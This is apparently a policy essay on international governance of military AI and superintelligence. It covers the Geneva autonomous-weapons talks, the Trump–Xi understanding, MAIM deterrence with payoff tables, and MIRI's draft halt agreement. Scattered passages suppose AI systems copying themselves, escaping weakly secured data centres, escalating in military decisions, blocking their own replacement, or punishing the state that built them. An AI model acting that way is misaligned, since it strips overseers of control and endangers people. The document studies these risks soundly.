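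About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the week. The text began as a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the majority offered a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. The text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two on Saturday morning, but Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status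 is unsettled.

Løvold, who publishes with Lex International, which favours a treaty, calls the outcome a failure. A diplomat who attended was slightly more hopeful and told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility". Both could be right, since the text rules nothing out but lets Russia or the United States block anything under the consensus rule. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding law must now look elsewhere. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties are obvious models, but the states that opposed binding rules in Geneva would probably not join a similar treaty. Their absence would matter more than it did for mines in 1997, because these weapons are useful to a country at war.

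### A gap between the two tracks

These talks concern how much authority a commander may hand to a machine, rather than loss of control. An AI agent that steals credentials and breaks into a company's servers is not a weapon, and no commander has given it authority. A rule on autonomous weapons also would not clearly cover software that recommends targets for a person to approve, even if the person approves them too quickly to check. In the Secretary-General's 2025 report, states did list AI that directly supports combat operations as a priority for future talks.

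Civilian bodies are working on the larger problem, but their mandates do not cover military AI. The UN's scientific panel and its new Global Dialogue on AI Governance deal only with non-military AI. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice asks developers to assess the risk that people could lose the ability to control, modify or shut down a model. Bruun and colleagues report that most major Western AI companies had signed the code by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The law behind the code exempts AI that is solely for military use.

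Suppose a company adapts a commercial model for a classified military network and removes some safeguards so that the model can plan cyberattacks. Civilian evaluators may have tested the original but would not see the adapted version. Diplomats in Geneva could discuss whether the model should be allowed to choose targets, but their talks would not cover whether it can copy itself to another machine. The army and the company might both test for that, but no outsider would know. The lack of outside checks matters because military systems may have unusually broad access to networks and weapons, which makes a failure of control more dangerous than in most offices.

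Rules on the use of force can limit the damage from a loss of control, though they do nothing to prevent one. For example, if an army never connects a model to its missile launchers, a model that escapes control has one fewer dangerous tool it can use.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two days before the Geneva conference ended. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an agreement on AI in military decisions. He called the technology "SI", for superintelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI in general.

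AsiaOne, which carried the Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major actions or operations. An air defence system that shot down a single drone by itself would break the first version but probably not the others.

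The report includes no Chinese statement, so the agreement rests on the account of one American official who wanted to present the trip as a success. Bessent did not define a "major" operation or say what being "involved" requires. The word could describe both a general who chooses the targets and a lieutenant who has four seconds to press a button. He also did not say whether the agreement covers cyberattacks, which an AI agent could carry out with less human help than an invasion. He mentioned other safeguards without describing them, and did not say how any of the commitments could be checked.

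The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi on keeping people in control of the use of nuclear weapons was narrower and firmer than the new understanding. The White House put it in writing and the Chinese government's summary of the meeting echoed it, so each side can quote it to the other. Deciding to use a nuclear weapon is also a much clearer act than starting a "major military operation". The new understanding, if it holds, covers far more of what armed forces do, but the 2024 statement is probably worth more because it is written and both governments acknowledge it, while only Washington has described the new understanding.

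Neither government gave up much in either year. A large operation involves thousands of people, so it is hard to imagine one starting today without any human involvement. Keeping the promise could mean giving up more later if machines start to fight faster than people can follow, and it would help to have made it before then.

The 2025 vote on nuclear command shows how far governments can be from making such a principle a common rule. The General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, voted against the resolution, as RSIS (2026) noted in an earlier commentary. China, India and Pakistan did not. The American vote did not strictly contradict the statement with Xi, because a rule on whole command and communication systems is much broader than one on the final decision.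 But it suggests that the United States prefers a promise it can interpret for itself.

Bessent said that rivalry over AI would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he defended limits on chip sales to China and warned of "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A joint text there, even one that only repeated Bessent's third version, would show whether China accepts it.

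### Preparation in the United States

Some American officials take the danger more seriously than the votes at the United Nations suggest. In a survey released on 2 September 2026, dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). Nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department or still did. But "dozens" doesn't show what share of respondents held this view, since forty officials would be two-thirds of sixty respondents but only 4% of a thousand. The answers also depend on whether the question set a deadline and how it defined losing control, which could mean anything from an AI briefly escaping a test to the end of human rule. The survey is good evidence that some people in the defence establishment are worried, but poor evidence of how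 common the worry is.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including systems that could match people across most tasks. The committee must study how such systems might develop and write policy on adopting them and managing their risks. Making one committee responsible for both adoption and risk is sensible, because officials who plan to use a system need to know how it fails. But members may find it awkward to recommend against a system that their own services want.

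The Pentagon has struggled to staff the office it made responsible in 2022 for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to congressional auditors cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Filling the other seven would cost little by the Pentagon's standards, so a shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. At the time, the Pentagon was giving a generative AI tool, GenAI.mil, to millions of service members, civilian staff and contractors. Other parts of the department also test and supervise AI, and the office may have hired since February.

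In October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Putting an intelligence chief in charge could help the government combine what it knows about foreign projects with what American companies report about their own. But much of the work will then probably be secret, and a foreign government may not be able to tell whether the force is meant to control superintelligence or to get it first.

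### NATO

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to systems that people can disengage or deactivate when they behave in unintended ways. However, the alliance has no common rule on which actions an AI system may take without a person's approval. One ally might let a system shoot down incoming drones automatically, while another requires an officer's consent for each shot. If the two defend the same stretch of border with linked systems, the stricter rule may have no effect, because the automatic system will already have fired.

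The allies disagree about the diplomacy too. By a count of the names that Bruun and colleagues list, 29 of NATO's 32 members sponsored the 2025 resolution on military AI that the United States voted against. Poland and Turkey abstained on the text on autonomous weapons, and Britain and France joined the United States in opposing the one on nuclear command. NATO decides by consensus, so an alliance position on AI would have to bridge all these differences.

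Even with a common threshold, the allies would still rely on technology they do not control. In 2025 NATO bought Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning system from the American company Palantir, for its operations command. Few allies have a company that could supply a frontier model. European governments can set conditions when they buy, but an American supplier can change or withdraw a model, and the American government can tell the supplier what to do. European armies could avoid this dependence by running open-weight models on their own machines, but many of the best ones are Chinese.

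Allies' dependence also gives the United States an opportunity. If the Pentagon demanded strong controls on the models it buys, allied armies buying the same products would probably get those controls too, with no treaty and little extra cost. Weak controls would spread in the same way, and the smaller allies have few ways to influence which the Pentagon accepts.

### Whether defence establishments should lead

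Defence ministries can pay for work that earns no profit, including the alignment research that their own systems need. They already handle dangerous technology, and they have secure premises where they can examine sensitive models that a company might refuse to show a university. They also have staff on duty at all hours. In many countries, a foreign ministry that learned of a runaway AI system would call the armed forces.

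Secrecy also affects other countries. Their laboratories cannot use a classified safety method, and a rival that cannot see what an army is doing will tend to assume the worst. It would have reason to, because research on keeping a model obedient also makes the model more useful in war. If the American and Chinese militaries each ran a secret control programme, each might reasonably treat the other's as part of an arms race.

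The deeper difficulty is that armed forces have a mission to field AI quickly. Officials told Vincent that AI must speed up American decisions against opposing militaries. She also cites research in which models making military decisions leaned towards rapid escalation and pre-emptive strikes, particularly under time pressure. An army that wants faster decisions is therefore creating the conditions in which the models performed worst. Brekelmans said that urgency about developing AI and urgency about using it responsibly "go hand-in-hand". That may be true of a careful ministry with enough staff, but the Pentagon has devoted contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars to developing AI and a three-person office to using it responsibly.

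AI companies also want to release their products before their competitors do, and their record supports what some defenders of a military lead would argue, that civilians face the same temptation. But a government can regulate a company from outside, whereas few governments have an agency that can overrule their own armed forces on national security. Civilian control of the military is supposed to provide that check, but it works only if the civilians know what to ask.

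The case for a defence role is therefore good where a state can act alone, as in procurement rules and incident response, and for hotlines, which only require a rival to answer. It is much weaker for verification, where a rival has to trust the result. A defence ministry could still finance the testing of AI verification methods, as the United States financed the seismic array in Norway, and leave a civilian institute in a smaller country to do the work and publish the results.

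## Deterrence between rivals in place of an agreement

A state that fears a rival's AI project can threaten to wreck it instead of waiting for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the leading powers to threaten each other in this way, and suggest how they could do it without starting a war. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

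A nuclear power deters an attack by promising to strike back afterwards. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would instead strike first, once it judged that a rival's AI project threatened its survival, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran from building a bomb. MAIM is mainly meant to deter "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out without people. The first state to achieve this might turn a lead of a few months into overwhelming military power. It might also lose control of what its systems built. Both possibilities would give other states reason to stop it.

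### What the threat depends on

Deterrence requires each state to see what the other is building. Satellites can spot large data centres, but Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that buildings and chips are poor guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less hardware than its American competitors. A government might miss an advance like that, or attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier development, also finds the reasoning circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, but a state would need something like inspections to know when to carry out the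 threat.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a recursion would probably take months or years, which leaves time to notice it, and that rivals would misread each other in any race to superintelligence. The second point is only partly convincing, because a policy of attacking on suspicion makes each misreading more dangerous. The first may be too hopeful, since even OpenAI reacted too late to its own agents in July, and a foreign intelligence service would have had less information. AI is also taking over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a laboratory crosses the line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague lines can deter too. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response. But outsiders would find it much harder to tell that a laboratory's researchers had stopped making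 the decisions than that a cyberattack had shut down the power grid.

To deter a rival, a state must also be able to do enough damage to the rival's AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are hard to hide underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. MIRI doubts that the damage would last, because developers can restore a sabotaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI development, and both continue more slowly.

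Hendrycks and Khoja would count a delay as a success, since they want to give states some years to arrange something more stable. A rival that had to protect its project would also have less to spend on research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Supporters of MAIM therefore advise states not to harden their projects too much. This advice conflicts with the aim of keeping AI under control, because a data centre that a foreign service can break into is also open to thieves, and weak defences might make it easier for a misbehaving model to escape.

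Deterrence works only if the rival believes the threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer to risk American dominance than to risk nuclear war by sabotaging American AI projects. Most governments also regard training a model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this view to change as the danger becomes clearer, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

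Hendrycks and Khoja have more trouble with a point from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation. A state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it may as well defy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defiance would leave the state worse off, because it would have to pay for defences and would reveal its hostile intentions. That is true, but it means that the threat works only if the state stands to lose more than the project. MIRI thinks that a state hoping for world dominance would accept the risk of a mere delay, and that its rival would have to threaten broader attacks, perhaps on targets unrelated to AI.

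This makes it harder to keep the conflict small. The plan relies on an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to missile strikes and wider hostilities, with a chance to back down at each step. Arnold fears that governments would skip steps, because a state that expects an attack on its own project has a reason to attack first, and its rival can work this out. Hendrycks and Khoja regard this as a general danger of racing to superintelligence, and think MAIM would reduce it by encouraging governments to explain what they would not tolerate.

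A further problem with the ladder is that an anonymous attack conveys very little. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, and also that early sabotage can signal to a rival that it has gone too far. But like Hugging Face in July, engineers at a sabotaged laboratory might not know who had attacked them, or even whether their own model had misbehaved.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step needed for deterrence to work. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These are one researcher's guesses,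 but multiplied together they give deterrence only about a 25% chance of working, even though each step is more likely than not.

### Why a race could defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from much the same point but is more hopeful about restraint. Advocates of an American race to superintelligence believe that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. The paper accepts these beliefs for the sake of argument and concludes that anyone who holds them should not want to race.

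If an American project would leave China defenceless, and Beijing knows it, Beijing has reason to attack before the project is finished. Good security does not help much, because if Chinese spies can steal the work, the United States gains no lead, and if they cannot, an attack becomes more tempting. China might hold off if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that either side would risk losing if it slowed down for safety.

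A state that avoided war could still lose control of its system. A system able to overwhelm the world's armies could also overwhelm the army of the country that built it. It would have to improve very fast to gain such a lead, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop controls. Even a system that obeyed perfectly would give a few officials or executives a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory intended to protect democracy could end democracy in the United States.

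The argument is strong against people who share its assumptions, but many governments may not share them. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the dominant view in American politics favoured a general technological lead over rushing to build superintelligence. A government that wants AI for economic growth can accept their whole argument and still continue developing AI, and its companies might reach superintelligence anyway. Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which seems doubtful because the companies that want to build superintelligence also sell the civilian products.

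### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness* (Levinson, 2026) uses the payoffs below to explain the game. State A's payoff comes first in each pair, and higher is better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
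| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both states racing is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither would gain by switching alone, although each would get 3 instead of 1 if both held back.

Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead. Their payoffs, rearranged so that A's again comes first, are as follows.

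| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now gets more by holding back too (10) than by racing (2). If B races, A still gets more by racing (1) than by holding back (0). There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both states hold back and one in which both race only because each expects the other to.

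The belief that racing could make people lose control of AI can turn the prisoner's dilemma into the trust dilemma. Suppose that if anyone races, people lose control of the system with probability *p*, and that this outcome is worth 0 to both states, the same as being dominated. Under Levinson's payoffs, racing alone then yields 5(1 − *p*) on average, while holding back together still yields 3. If the rival holds back, racing is therefore better when *p* is below 40%, and holding back is better when it is above. If the rival races, racing yields 1 − *p* on average and holding back yields 0, so each state would join a race that had already begun.

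By the same calculation, a state must think the probability that its rival is holding back is greater than (1 − *p*)/(4*p* − 1) before it holds back itself.

| Chance of losing control | Payoff from racing alone | Game | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 41% | 2.95 | Trust dilemma | 92% |
| 50% | 2.5 | Trust dilemma | 50% |
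| 70% | 1.5 | Trust dilemma | 17% |

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. With their payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is holding back too. But that threshold depends on how large a benefit they assume mutual restraint brings. Two governments just worried enough to prefer restraint would need nearly perfect verification.

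The switching point also depends on how bad losing control would be. If it were worth −10 to both states, far worse than domination, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a *p* of about 13%. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, collected estimates of catastrophe from prominent figures in AI that ranged from 10% to 25%, so they fall on both sides of that point. He warns that such numbers express personal confidence and are not measured odds. Two well-informed governments could therefore believe they were playing different games. In the first version, if one thought *p* was 20% and the other thought it was 50%, the confident one would race whatever the other did, and the worried one, expecting this, would race as well.

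A very worried government might hold back regardless. Suppose each racer adds an independent 20% chance of losing control, again worth −10 to everyone. If a rival is already racing, joining in has an expected value of about −3, while staying out has an expected value of −2.

Deterrence can also make racing alone worse than mutual restraint. Suppose neither state fears losing control of AI, but a rival can disable a lone racer's project with probability *s*, leaving both states with a payoff of 1. The expected payoff from racing alone is then 5 − 4*s*, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if *s* is more than half. A threat of sabotage that is likely enough to succeed could therefore create a trust dilemma even between governments that do not take the AI control problem seriously. If sabotage only delays the racer, the racer keeps more of the prize, so sabotage must be more likely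 to succeed to deter it.

### Showing restraint

A government could also try to make its rival less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states, even if it could. The paper does not call on the United States to stop building the AI. It compares this restraint to US policy in the Cold War, when the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win.

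A state could try to show that its intentions are good by sending a costly signal, one that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by faking. For example, the United States could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, knowing that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. But a country with overwhelming power might not care much about its reputation, and American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary. American intentions could also change, because new people took office or because power changed the people already there, so Beijing would have to trust future American governments too.

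Patell and Guest's other method is a "foreclosure guarantee", which would make the attack difficult or impossible. In a similar proposal by Delaney, the United States could write into its models' governing rules that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a replacement that lacks this rule. This would be more convincing than a speech if foreigners could check it, but a model that blocked its own government's attempts to replace it would itself be a control problem.

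Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that decisive superiority is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 50% chance that it would then use it against China. The chance of all three is 12.5%. If American signals cut the chance of hostile use to 20%, the combined chance falls to 5%, which might be low enough to keep Beijing from attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja believe no rival could rely on such assurances. Patell and Guest agree that reassurance is very hard if a rival is certain of American superiority and hostility, but think real governments will be less certain.

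Even if China fully trusted American intentions, an American AI accident could still harm it. To address a rival's fear of such an accident, a government would have to slow its own work or let others see its safety measures.

Two RAND papers propose alternatives to threatening preventive war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines mutual restraint and assurance with resilience, while Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) would make AI industry and infrastructure better able to survive disruption. Making AI projects resilient is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which requires them to stay vulnerable. Resilience gives a rival less reason to strike but also takes away its means of stopping a reckless project, so it suits a government that fears war more than losing control of AI.

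### Punishing a state that breaks an agreement

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (David Manheim, October 2026) suggests a way to strengthen whatever agreements states do reach. Manheim proposes a public understanding that anyone who gains by breaking an agreement on AI should face a punishment larger than the gain. Unusually, he relies on the future superintelligence to do the punishing. He argues that a superintelligence that shared human values would recognise treachery and might refuse to reward the state that built it, or might penalise that state, while building one that did not share them would have been foolish anyway.

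The proposal would require little, and it addresses a real difficulty. Other states could not easily punish a country that had already gained decisive power, but the AI system that gave it that power perhaps could. In Levinson's payoffs, a state gains 2 by breaking an agreement. If the chance that the AI would enforce the rule were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 20 to remove the incentive to break the agreement.

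But a state that cheated would probably try to build a system that obeyed it and ignored earlier promises. Manheim calls such a system untrustworthy and self-defeating for its creators. A defence ministry is likely to disagree, since it wants systems that follow orders. It could also train the model to disregard the rule. The larger objection is that a government could not correct an AI that punishes it, so states would give up some control over AI to discourage cheating. Manheim claims only that the understanding would shift incentives slightly, which is plausible. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh fears about national survival.

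### Who bears the burden

Only a few states could threaten to attack a rival's AI projects. They would pay for the spies and cyber units, leave their own data centres vulnerable, and face retaliation. Free riding is not much of an obstacle, though, because the United States or China would threaten the other for its own protection. Russia might do so too, and Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to attack AI projects, since it has less hope of keeping up.

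Other countries would benefit if the threats slowed a dangerous project, but they would have no say in when to carry them out. A strike on an overseas data centre where Chinese companies rent computing would hit the country that hosts it. After an attack on a data centre in Virginia, Canada and the European allies could have to discuss NATO's mutual defence clause, even though they had no say in what was running there. The most extreme measure on Delaney's list is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across a wide area and affect neighbouring countries.

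Smaller states also cannot decide what the threats are meant to prevent. The great powers might tolerate considerable accident risk as long as neither pulled ahead, and smaller states that cannot make threats of their own would have to accept that risk.

### From a standoff to an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to cooperation. They argue that wary governments would not accept limits without ways to detect and stop violations, and that the standoff would give them a reason to develop them. Delaney adds that if China were frightened enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects, which would make it easier for Washington to slow down.

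The Cold War supports them to some extent. The hotline and the partial test ban both came within a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But by then, the United States and the Soviet Union had both possessed nuclear weapons for fourteen years. If a recursion takes months, the United States and China will have much less time to learn from a crisis.

The payoffs suggest that a strong threat can make holding back worthwhile for each state if the other does the same, but cannot show either state that the other is holding back. For that they would need evidence, such as inspection results or records of where chips have gone. MIRI would start with red lines on chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor long before AI takes over research. Politicians might still refuse to negotiate under threat, for fear of seeming to give in to blackmail.

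Without such evidence, deterrence probably only delays the race, and it could make a later agreement harder. A government whose data centres had been sabotaged would have good reason to rebuild them secretly underground, where foreign inspectors would have more trouble finding them.

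## A coalition led by the United States and China

A written agreement could give each government evidence about its rival, which a threat of sabotage cannot. The fullest draft, by researchers at MIRI, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes that the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence together and then bring in all other countries. The halt would last until developers knew how to proceed safely, which could take decades.

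Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspectors might see secrets, and companies and investors would lose money. They think that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these sacrifices.

### The rules

In the first of the draft's fifteen articles, every member promises not to build superintelligence, to stop anyone on its territory from building it, and to help with, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against outsiders. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the working rules limit training runs, chips and research, which inspectors can measure or observe.

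An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy and appoint the head of a technical body that coordinates inspections. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's actions. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI might join later, but the draft does not name any. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change the limits immediately. The change could last up to thirty days, after which the Council would have to approve it.

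The limits on training are counted in computing operations.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Declared in advance, approved and monitored |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ training operations, a hundredth of the threshold that Californian law uses to define a frontier model. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using older models of any size, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

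Limits on what a model can do would make more sense than limits on computing, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* admits that nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take, and calls its choice of 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble.

To enforce the limits, members would move every group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the Council could cap production.

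The draft gives members 120 days to find and declare all these clusters. An appendix to the same paper sets a slower schedule, in which governments register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, while the smallest take two years. The slower schedule is more plausible, since MIRI concedes that clusters of sixteen chips probably cannot be monitored reliably.

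The draft's most unusual rules restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, research on training models across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. Research on a single application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Each member would enforce the rules on its own researchers, while American and Chinese officials would interview those researchers and place auditors in former AI laboratories. One precedent is a 1946 American law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, although the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

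### One training run

Suppose a company in Texas wants to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²³ operations on 1,000 H100s. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, the training would take about six days. The chips are already in a declared data centre, and the US government has given the technical body their location and serial numbers.

The training run falls between the two thresholds, so the United States must report it before it starts and include all the code and data and an estimate of how much computing it will use. An American and a Chinese inspector then visit the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing banned research. Both inspectors must approve the run in writing. If either refuses, Washington could dispute the refusal, but the company itself cannot appeal.

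During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. It can also test the finished model to see whether the limits need to change.

The company could break the ban just by leaving the chips running, since they would pass 10²⁴ operations after about eleven and a half days. Cameras, power readings and the inspectors should reveal this, and the technical body could rerun parts of the declared work to check the company's account. The United States would then have to stop the run.

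A breach is harder to deal with if the US government is involved in it. China could demand an explanation, and the United States would have to acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and respond within five days. China could also ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. But such a visit needs the Council's consensus, so the United States could veto an inspection of its own data centre. In 1946 Baruch proposed abolishing the veto on punishment, which the Soviet Union would not accept. Scher and colleagues keep the veto, which makes the agreement easier to sign but also makes it harder to catch a great power breaking it. To compensate, they would let each power rely on its own intelligence services and see everything the technical body learns.

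If all else failed, China could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The attacker must have credible evidence, explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat is over. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action later, but since it decides by consensus, China could probably block a finding against itself. It is hard to imagine an American president accepting a Chinese attack on Texas on the grounds that it was proportionate under a treaty. The agreement therefore still depends on the threat behind MAIM, though its written limits and inspection records should make an attack caused by a misunderstanding less likely.

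### A military coalition or a non-proliferation bargain

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this draft agreement to a defensive military coalition, in which rivals join forces to defeat an urgent threat, and lists seven such coalitions. It argues that the comparison most people would make, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is misleading because non-proliferation keeps a dangerous technology away from the wrong people, whereas this agreement would keep it from everyone, including the superpowers.

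| Coalition | Enemy | Rivals who joined | Years it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellenic League, 481–479 BC | Persia | Athens and Sparta | 2 |
| Holy League, 1571–73 | Ottoman Empire | Venice and Spain | 2 |
| Crimean War alliance, 1854–56 | Russia | Britain and France | 2 |
| First World War Allies, 1914–18 | Central Powers | Russia and Japan | 4 |
| Second United Front, 1936–46 | Japan | Chinese Nationalists and Communists | 10 |
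| Second World War Allies, 1939–45 | Axis | Soviet Union and the Western powers | 6 |
| Coalition against Islamic State, 2014–19 | Islamic State | United States and, in a parallel campaign, Iran | 5 |

The comparison to the Second World War is meant to explain why governments would accept such a costly agreement. At the peak of the war, the United States spent more than 40% of its GDP on it. MIRI also thinks deterrence alone would fail, because some companies and governments want superintelligence too much to be scared off, so others would have to make them unable to build it.

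MIRI anticipates the objection that the threat from superintelligence is not clear, external or defeatable, and replies that it will become clearer with time. In some of these cases, the threat became clear only through an attack. The Soviet Union, for example, signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and joined the Allies only after Germany invaded it. An AI disaster on that scale might leave nobody able to form a coalition.

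A bigger difficulty is that the threat can come from inside the coalition. A member that secretly trains a larger model creates the danger this agreement is meant to prevent, whereas a wartime ally that secretly builds extra tanks is still helping. Members must therefore watch each other at least as closely as they watch outsiders. Also, none of the coalitions on the list lasted more than ten years, and Venice left the Holy League by making its own peace with the Ottomans. A halt could need to last several times as long, with no battles to show that the danger was real.

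MIRI's later *Summary* of the draft compares the agreement to nuclear non-proliferation. Both comparisons are partly true. A shared danger might bring the United States and China together, but they would then treat other countries much as the nuclear powers have treated countries without nuclear weapons.

### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues say that no government is ready to sign. MIRI answers that many policies look impossible until a crisis, public pressure or a change of mind among officials suddenly makes them possible. It also suggests that the two powers work toward an agreement in stages, starting with a joint declaration on responsible AI that includes a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next would come hotlines, confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. After that, the two powers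 would negotiate limits and jointly test inspections.

The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting has something in common with the first stage, but it concerns military decisions.

Nearly all of MIRI's replies depend on leaders believing that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone. MIRI expects this belief to make governments accept intrusive inspections, spend billions on them and punish cheats. Leaders who believed this might well do so. But in MIRI's own plausible scenario, only one of the two powers is fairly confident of the danger, while the other has just enough doubt to hesitate. The doubtful power would face a trust dilemma at best, and it might sign an agreement but skimp on enforcing it.

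### States that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about others, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. A coalition therefore has to control holdouts, but MIRI argues that it can do this without every country joining.

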